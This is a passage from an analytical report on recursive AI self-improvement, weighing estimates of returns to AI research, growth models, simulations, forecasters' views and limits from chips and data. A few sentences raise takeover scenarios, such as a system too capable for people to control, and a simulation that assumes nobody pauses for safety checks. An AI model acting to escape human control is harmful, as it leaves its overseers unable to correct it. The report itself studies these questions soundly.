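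### The objection from diminishing returns

The best evidence that research gets harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad's case against the third premise relies on this general pattern.

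Falling research productivity means that β is above zero, but r can still be above 1, as the chip example suggests. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled about every two years over four decades, it doubled about 20 times, which makes r roughly 5. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks both may be somewhat too high.

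Better chips help engineers design the next ones, but this did not cause runaway progress because people still did most of the work. Doubling chip performance was nowhere near equivalent to doubling the research workforce, so E was not proportional to A in the growth equation. The claim about AI is that full automation would make E proportional to A.

Evidence from the economy as a whole is less favourable to an explosion. Research effort has grown faster than output per person, which implies an r below 1. If an AI company automated its research and had similar returns, its progress would fade. The evidence from chips therefore isn't enough to dismiss the objection, and the answer depends on r for AI software.

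### Estimates of r for AI software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency and gets a continuous growth rate for software quality of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07.

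Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, run from 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Forethought reports earlier figures from Epoch AI, including 1.4 for vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Another Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses 1.2. The table shows estimates with published or derived ranges, most of them 90% or 95% intervals.

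| Field | Central r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought, second report |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several fields, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Language models are also the most relevant field, which counts in favour of an acceleration. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7, consistent with anything from a rapid fade to a very rapid acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, r was above 1 in 56% of cases.

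Chess is the exception, and its data are unusually good. Erdil and colleagues tracked the efficiency of one open-source program, Stockfish, through its updates from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's r was probably below 1, even though the period includes a large jump in 2020, when developers added neural networks. But chess programs are not much like language models, so this result is only weak direct evidence about AI research.

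The estimates also overlap in their data, methods and authors. Ho worked on both the 2024 survey and the 2025 estimates, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's first report, are among Chan's co-authors. The estimates' rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced them from different data.

Forethought got an r of about 4 in a crude comparison across algorithms in general, because the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7%. Its overall best guess for AI software was an r between 1 and 4, after allowing for new abilities and for improvements that add to the gains from better training. It lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for research on a fixed stock of chips.

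### How the estimates could be wrong

Compute is the main reason to suspect the estimates are too high. While companies hired more researchers, they also bought far more chips, which let the researchers run more and larger experiments. An estimate that divides progress by labour alone credits researchers with some of the progress that came from the chips. When Tadepalli counts experimental compute as an input alongside staff, the growth rate of inputs rises from 0.86 to about 1.15. The same 0.92 of efficiency growth then gives an r of 0.8. That figure is still the return when labour and compute grow together, and the return to labour alone would be lower.

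Some software improvements also help mainly at large scale. Tadepalli cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Using this factor alone would reduce r to about 0.1. That is surely too pessimistic, because a company with today's chips would already be working at a scale where the other innovations help. But Forethought points out that each increase in scale may also have opened up easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. With a fixed stock of chips, no new improvements would open up in this way.

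How researchers count labour probably biases r in the other direction. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish papers in each field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. Erdil and colleagues explain that a narrow count tends to grow faster than a broad one because young fields start small. If the number of researchers left out grew more slowly than the number counted, then total research labour did too, and each doubling of labour produced more progress than estimated.

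The estimate of r depends heavily on which staff are counted. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff grow by about 23% a year across the whole AI sector, compared with about 140% at the leading laboratories. Dividing the same efficiency growth by the sector-wide rate gives an r of about 4.4 instead of 1.07. The right measure is presumably somewhere in between, since researchers outside the leading laboratories contribute to frontier models but many of them work on other things.

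The estimates also leave out some progress. Most measure only the efficiency of a model's main training run, but developers also improve models afterwards and give them better tools. Forethought thinks that including these improvements could up to double r, and that counting new abilities as well as lower costs could plausibly up to double it again. These figures are guesses, but it seems right that both changes would raise r. If a slightly better researcher can find ideas that any number of weaker ones would miss, improvements in ability add more to research than a count of copies suggests.

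The implications of using training efficiency to represent the growth of the AI workforce are less clear. How many AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run, while training efficiency measures how much compute is needed to train the models. Training gains can still produce more capable researchers, but converting those gains into a number of researchers requires Chan and colleagues' assumption that the effective workforce grows in proportion to them. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and they don't know whether r is similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

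Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running models has grown about 3.2-fold a year and training efficiency about 2.7-fold, and either rate would give an r somewhat above 1. But the estimate for running models comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether Tadepalli's model produces an explosion, more than learning all the other inputs together.

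The data may also be too noisy for this kind of estimate to work well. Erdil and colleagues suggest a basic test of whether a measure of research labour predicts progress better than assuming that labour has no effect. They found that the available measures often fail it. Labour obviously matters to research, so the failure suggests that the measures are poor or that there is too little data. Both are good reasons to take the wide intervals seriously. The flaws do not all bias the estimates in the same direction, and r could easily be above or below 1.

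### How λ changes the speed

The 17-month figure is questionable too, because its λ of 1.40 is above 1, the upper limit economists usually set. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as though adding people made each of them more productive. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which would put λ well below 1.

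An unrealistic λ does not necessarily make r wrong, because many pairs of λ and β give the same ratio. Tadepalli notes that data on growth rates can determine that ratio without determining λ. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, but the time it takes to reach a tenfold pace depends on the difference between them. The next table repeats Chan and colleagues' calculation with other values, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

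| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 96% | 91 months |

Lowering λ to its usual ceiling adds six months, and lowering it to 0.5 more than doubles the total time. λ could be lower still, because Forethought's guess that automation would make progress three to six times faster implies a λ of only about 0.2 if the workforce becomes a thousand times larger. With r still at 1.39 and Forethought's starting doubling time of one or two months, reaching ten times the initial pace would then take two to four years.

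The length of the first doubling matters as much. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues report, the first doubling would take about 7.6 months. Every time in the table would then be about two-thirds longer, and Chan and colleagues' 17 months would become 29.

The bottom row uses Tadepalli's central estimate of r. In that case, progress keeps accelerating on its own, but it takes more than seven years to reach ten times its starting pace. Unless automation also brought a large jump at the start, progress during most of that period would be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

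## How fast and how far a takeoff could go

People who argue about a "fast takeoff" tend to treat three questions as one: whether progress accelerates, how steeply, and how far it gets before it levels off. If r is above 1, progress speeds up by itself, but perhaps very slowly, as on Tadepalli's central estimate. It could also speed up sharply and then stop within months because little was left to improve.

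### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Let A again be the quality of AI software, and suppose the rate at which A improves depends only on A. Growth is *exponential* if dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant, so that A rises by the same percentage every year. It is *faster than exponential* if that percentage keeps rising, and *singular* if A reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord shows that whether faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the equation. Economists usually use dA/dt = kA^m, in which A does so for any m above 1. If dA/dt = kA ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm, the percentage growth rate rises for ever, but A is finite at every date. In every case in the table, A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year.

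| Time | Exponential: dA/dt = 0.69A | Faster than exponential: dA/dt = 0.69A ln A | Singular: dA/dt = 0.25A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.9 years | 7.5 | 13 | 40 |
| 2 years | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 3 years | 16 | 256 | – |
| 4 years | 32 | 65,536 | – |

Growth is singular if the times taken by each small gain add up to a finite total. If dA/dt = f(A), that total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. For the singular case above, this is the integral of 4/A² from 2 to infinity, which is two years. For the other two cases, the total is infinite.

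After 18 months the last two columns are at 7.1 and 8, and current measures of AI capability are too rough to tell these figures apart. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion. Even if monthly growth kept rising by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, A would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

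Ord uses r for the growth equation's exponent m, which equals 1 + λ − β, while this report uses r for λ/β. Ord's exponent is therefore 1 + β(r − 1), so it exceeds 1 exactly when r does. With Chan and colleagues' values, both are about 1.39 because β is close to 1. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed at 1.39, Ord's exponent would be only 1.14.

In Chan and colleagues' equation, the pace of progress takes 17 months to rise tenfold and reaches infinity about two months later. Nearly all of the growth falls in those last two months, where the equation is least believable.

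### Ord's theorem about generation times

Differential equations like these assume that every improvement feeds back at once. In practice, a person or an AI system has to build the improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore models progress in steps, each of which adds a finite amount to A and takes a certain generation time.

If a generation can never take less than three months, at most four fit into a year and 40 into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date, however large the gains become. In the continuous model, dA/dt = A² makes A infinite at a finite date. With a fixed generation time, the same rule gives growth like that in the table's middle column, which is extremely fast but always finite.

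Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times therefore have to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep their total finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued in the same way, shrink too slowly and eventually add up to more than any number of years, whereas times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 never add up to more than two years.

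Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, adding only 1/n to A in the nth generation is enough to produce one.

Ord illustrates this with an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI systems take over the work of improving them. Each doubling makes the AI systems twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years. The next table repeats the example with a loop that cannot take less than three months.

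| Time since AI took over | Computing speed, no minimum | Computing speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two paths are identical for three and three-quarter years. After that, the loop with a minimum settles into ordinary exponential growth, doubling every three months instead of every two years. If the minimum were one week, the loop would eventually double 52 times a year instead of four.

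Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each generation of AI improvement must take. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes AI research better, and their gains would soon run out. Designing a better way to pretrain models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI systems took over the research and generation times fell, continue for a while at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off.

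The theorem rules out something that hardly anyone expected, so it is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion. Its practical use is to show how much the shortest achievable generation time matters. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A curve may also rise towards infinity only because of the measure chosen. METR's time horizon, for example, would become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the model were still poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

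Growth without a singularity could still be too fast for institutions. If AI research simply ran at ten times its present speed, with no further acceleration, a regulation that took two years to write and adopt would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable ones. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts for related reasons that the debate about AI safety should centre on whether an explosion is near. <br>

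### A simulation of the size and length of an explosion

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate answers to all three questions in the second of the Forethought reports. Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that the number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They ran the simulation many times, drawing its main inputs at random from these ranges.

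| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Speed-up exponent for extra parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An exponent of 0.3 in the last row means doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by 23%. The model also lowers r by a fixed amount each time the software doubles in quality, so that r reaches zero when no improvement is left. With the middle values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

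Davidson and Houlden measure the explosion in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, from chips and software together. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They found a 57% chance that the explosion would fit at least three years of progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it would fit ten years into one. The chance of fitting three years into four months was 41%. They consider 30 years of progress in one year out of reach without a major change in how AI works.

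These results depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. In the model, software accounts for half of recent progress, so it has to advance at six times its recent pace to deliver three years of overall progress in one year, and at 20 times to deliver ten. The assumed range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of exceeding six and a 17% chance of reaching 20. Both figures are close to the simulation's results, although progress in individual runs speeds up or fades after the start. Acceleration matters more for short bursts. The initial speed-up alone would give a 21% chance of three years of progress in four months, about half the simulated figure.

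The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five researchers who answered a survey expected overall progress to become between two and 20 times faster. A simple economic formula gives a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, by multiplying a 2.8-fold gain from having 30 times as many researchers by a 5.5-fold gain from their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easy improvements.

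The room for improvement is even more of a guess. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and assume that training the first AI system able to automate research takes 10^28. Allowing for error, AI training could become between a hundred and a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. They then multiply that range by another 10^4 to 10^10, because people learn from little data, much of it badly organised, and because biology restricts how brains can work. For comparison, the saving on GPT-2 over seven years was 700-fold. If the limit is much lower than they estimate, an explosion could start quickly but not go far.

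### Sudden jumps and gradual takeoffs

The older dispute was about whether a takeoff would come as a surprise. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating it in late 2008, and their collected exchanges run to more than 700 pages. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within days. One of his reasons was that fairly modest changes to the brains of our ape ancestors produced a species that could build cities and rockets, which suggests that a small improvement in the right place can have enormous effects.

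Hanson accepted that machines would eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but not that one small team could bring this about alone. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the scenario he rejected, in which a team with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" finds one big innovation in AI software. Hanson saw intelligence as many abilities, improved by many innovations from many places. He thought rivals would copy or buy most of these innovations, so the leader would not get far ahead.

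Yudkowsky's best reply is that an AI project could keep its discoveries to itself and put all of them into its next system. By contrast, knowledge leaks between countries, which helps explain why the leading national economy does not keep pulling further ahead of the others.

So far Hanson has been right about the small team. Today's leading systems come from companies with thousands of staff and enormous numbers of chips, and several of these companies are close together. But they could well keep their best research systems private. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep such systems for internal use and a fifth expected public release. A lead of a few months would matter much more if the leader's research were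 speeding up.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrived. By his test, as AI Impacts records it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve growth several times faster than any the world economy has sustained.

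Yudkowsky objected that the economy might grow at its usual pace until AI was powerful enough to take over, because weaker systems would spread too slowly to change it much. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that output figures can also hide steady progress. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and its output grows tenfold every year while the rest stays constant. World output then grows by 9% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third.

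AI has improved through a long series of intermediate systems, as Christiano expected, but world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years. His timeline has also shortened. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If that happened and the economy then took off, the takeoff could count as fast by his own test.

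### Chollet's argument from surroundings

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, made a different objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence always depends on its surroundings. A human brain achieves little without a body, an upbringing and a culture, and most of what people can do depends on tools, books and institutions. Improving the brain alone would therefore soon stop helping, because its surroundings would limit what it could do. He also noted that science already builds on its own results, yet advances at a roughly steady pace while the resources going into it grow exponentially.

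The point about science is another version of the argument from diminishing returns, and it also depends on the value of r. The point about surroundings is harder to answer in general, but AI research is an unusually favourable case because much of it takes place inside data centres, where an AI system can run its own experiments.

Patel (2026) adds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI researchers have good ways to measure general progress, such as a model's prediction error on text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements also carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for generating images.

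One critic whom Patel quotes replied that choosing the right measure is most of the work. Progress in AI research also need not bring equal progress elsewhere. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of system good at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested in a podcast discussion that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world, according to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

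Christiano thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with or control. It might learn quickly from experience once it was outside the data centre. If so, its surroundings would delay the spread of its abilities but not limit them to a low level. Chollet's argument therefore seems a better reason to expect uneven progress than to expect no explosion in AI research itself.

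### What forecasters expect now

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Still, sixteen had some technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

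Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. The sample may also lean toward people who believe in rapid progress, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal connections or recommendations.

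Several well-known forecasters have since moved towards expecting a faster takeoff. Patel described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

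Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI systems had solved hundreds of important problems by combining known ideas with great persistence. He argues that the same approach should work even better in AI research, because companies care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without those abilities.

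John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, took part in the same September 2026 discussion as Millidge. He thought AI might surpass top human experts at all work done on a computer within three to four years. But he also said that each new model astonishes people and then starts to seem slow-witted after some use, and he thought this pattern might repeat more often than people expect.

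Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, remains more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is still earlier than he expected in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of an explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

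Erdil traces the disagreement to whether better AI systems could keep finding large improvements on a fixed stock of chips and data. For an explosion of the size under discussion, this feedback loop would have to produce many tenfold gains in efficiency before it faded. Erdil thinks the present evidence is too weak to make that likely.

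## Limits from computing power, data and unautomated tasks

Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate comes from an equation whose only input is research labour. AI research also needs chips, data, time and, for now, people to do some of the work. If any of these stays scarce while AI labour becomes abundant, an acceleration could stall even with r well above 1.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

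AI researchers find out what works mainly by running experiments, which use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its models, and 90% for experiments. A million automated researchers would have plenty of ideas, but they would have to share the chips for testing them. They would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments.

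Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states this objection with a formula that economists use for production from labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and Y is research output, each set to 1 at the start. The weight α measures how much compute matters at that point. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute raises output by 0.5%. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, the two are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If ρ is below zero, they are *complements*, and a shortage of either limits output. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

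If ρ is negative and the stock of chips stays fixed at K = 1 while AI labour grows without limit, L^ρ falls towards zero and output can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the starting output, when ρ = −0.2, and twice the starting output when ρ = −1.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
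| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Research could not stay at its top speed for long either, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and output could no longer rise to compensate.

Researchers at Epoch AI based this argument on American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. They concluded that a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

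There are good reasons to distrust these figures for AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times faster. If that is right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4, because better staff alone would already exceed the ceiling that value implies.

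Bottlenecks also tend to weaken over time, as people find ways to make better use of whatever is plentiful. With abundant labour, a laboratory could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early and put more effort into improvements that need little testing. Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. I would treat that range as an informed guess, because it rests partly on the author's sense, from talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten is implausible.

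The equal weights are also a guess, and the ceiling depends heavily on them. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if α is 0.5, about 410 if α is 0.3, and 6 if α is 0.7. AI companies have been adding chips faster than staff. If chips and staff are complements, staff may now be the scarcer input, which would mean a low α and a high ceiling.

In reality, the stock of chips is also growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3-fold a year. The ceiling in this formula is proportional to compute, so it would rise at the same rate if power and finance for new data centres kept up, but this would make little difference over a few months.

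### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

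Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are substitutes, companies should have spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, whereas if they are complements, the share going to researchers should have grown, because a company with cheap chips would need more people to use them. In the data, spending shifted towards compute, and they estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a fixed supply of chips would be no obstacle, and an explosion would need only r above 1.

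They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies' shift towards compute now looks like spending more on the input that had become relatively more expensive, as happens with complements. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Since σ cannot be negative in the model, the result amounts to zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

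If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ = 1, as in the top row of the table, an explosion requires r to be above 2 when the weights are equal. Forethought's first report assumed σ = 1, so it halved its range for r to allow for fixed chips.

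The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, presumably because it defines research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio has little effect on the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

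The constant ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate, which uses training compute to explain research compute per employee. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the same quantity is partly on both sides of the analysis. That leaves little variation for prices to explain, so a σ near zero is less surprising than it looks.

The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments, each 1% of the size of its largest training run, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. If the company keeps testing models of the same capability, it can run 200 experiments. If it instead uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips, and tests ideas at 1% of the new size, it can still run only 100. Chan and colleagues point out that efficiency gains cancel out in this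 way in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

Forethought replies that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of full size. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of full size, they get a thousand times as many useful experiments, but only once. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed gain of this kind changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, which a great deal of cheap labour could plausibly achieve.

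Forethought also argues from history that algorithmic progress does not depend on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments that anyone can run has been falling for a decade. At recent growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training runs and 3.3-fold for chips, it falls by about a quarter each year. Algorithmic progress did not slow over that period. But much of the measured progress may have come from the growth of the training runs themselves rather than from new discoveries, which would weaken the argument.

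### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Earlier research estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. Together, the innovations they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer. Even with published estimates for innovations they could not test, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

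Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. As Gundlach and colleagues trained larger models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold. Extended to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold advantage. Choosing Hoffmann's proportions of model size and data over Kaplan's adds another factor of 3.7. With everything else included, the total comes to 3,360, and these two changes account for 88% of it when counted in doublings. (Tadepalli's figure of almost 7,000 comes from an earlier version of the study.)

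A company could therefore have recorded large gains in algorithmic efficiency year after year by training bigger transformers, without discovering anything new. The measured rate of improvement also depends on which models are used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models of one modern type. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

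A fixed stock of chips would stop this kind of progress. It could also make discoveries harder, because an idea that matters at large scale may look useless in a small test. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments predicted the loss of much larger models well, which supports extrapolating from small models. But the experiments also led to the wrong advice about model size, partly because the models tested were too small. Conversely, Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

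Ho takes the finding seriously but doubts the numbers. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, and the comparison extends to about 10^23, so the trend has to hold over an untested millionfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho adds that the project was short of compute.

Ho also thinks that better training data explain much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text generated by other models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If gains from data depend less on scale, a company might keep making them with the chips it already has. But copying a larger model only reproduces existing abilities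 with less compute. It doesn't improve the best model, so this example supports an explosion less than it first appears to.

Ho's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year overall, much faster than the threefold that most estimates of r assume. This difference alone would roughly double r. But scale dependence makes an explosion less likely, and Ho ended up considering one less likely than before, with about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a single year. Forethought finds the compute objection unconvincing and argues for the opposite conclusion, but its estimate of a 10–40% chance of a similar increase on fixed chips overlaps with Ho's.

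Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would do more to settle this than further analysis of old data. An AI company could give some of its research teams much less compute than others and see how far they fell behind. Ho also suggests repeating tests like Gundlach's on much larger models.

### Human text and machine-made data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that between 2026 and 2032, training sets would become about as large as the whole stock of public human text. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, and an explosion would presumably need data faster still.

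Developers can already partly get around the limited supply of human-written training data by using reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. This works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Because nobody has to write the solutions, training can continue beyond what human experts can demonstrate. The method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training method, run a test and see whether the result improved. It suits biology less well, because a check may take weeks in a laboratory and the answer may be unclear.

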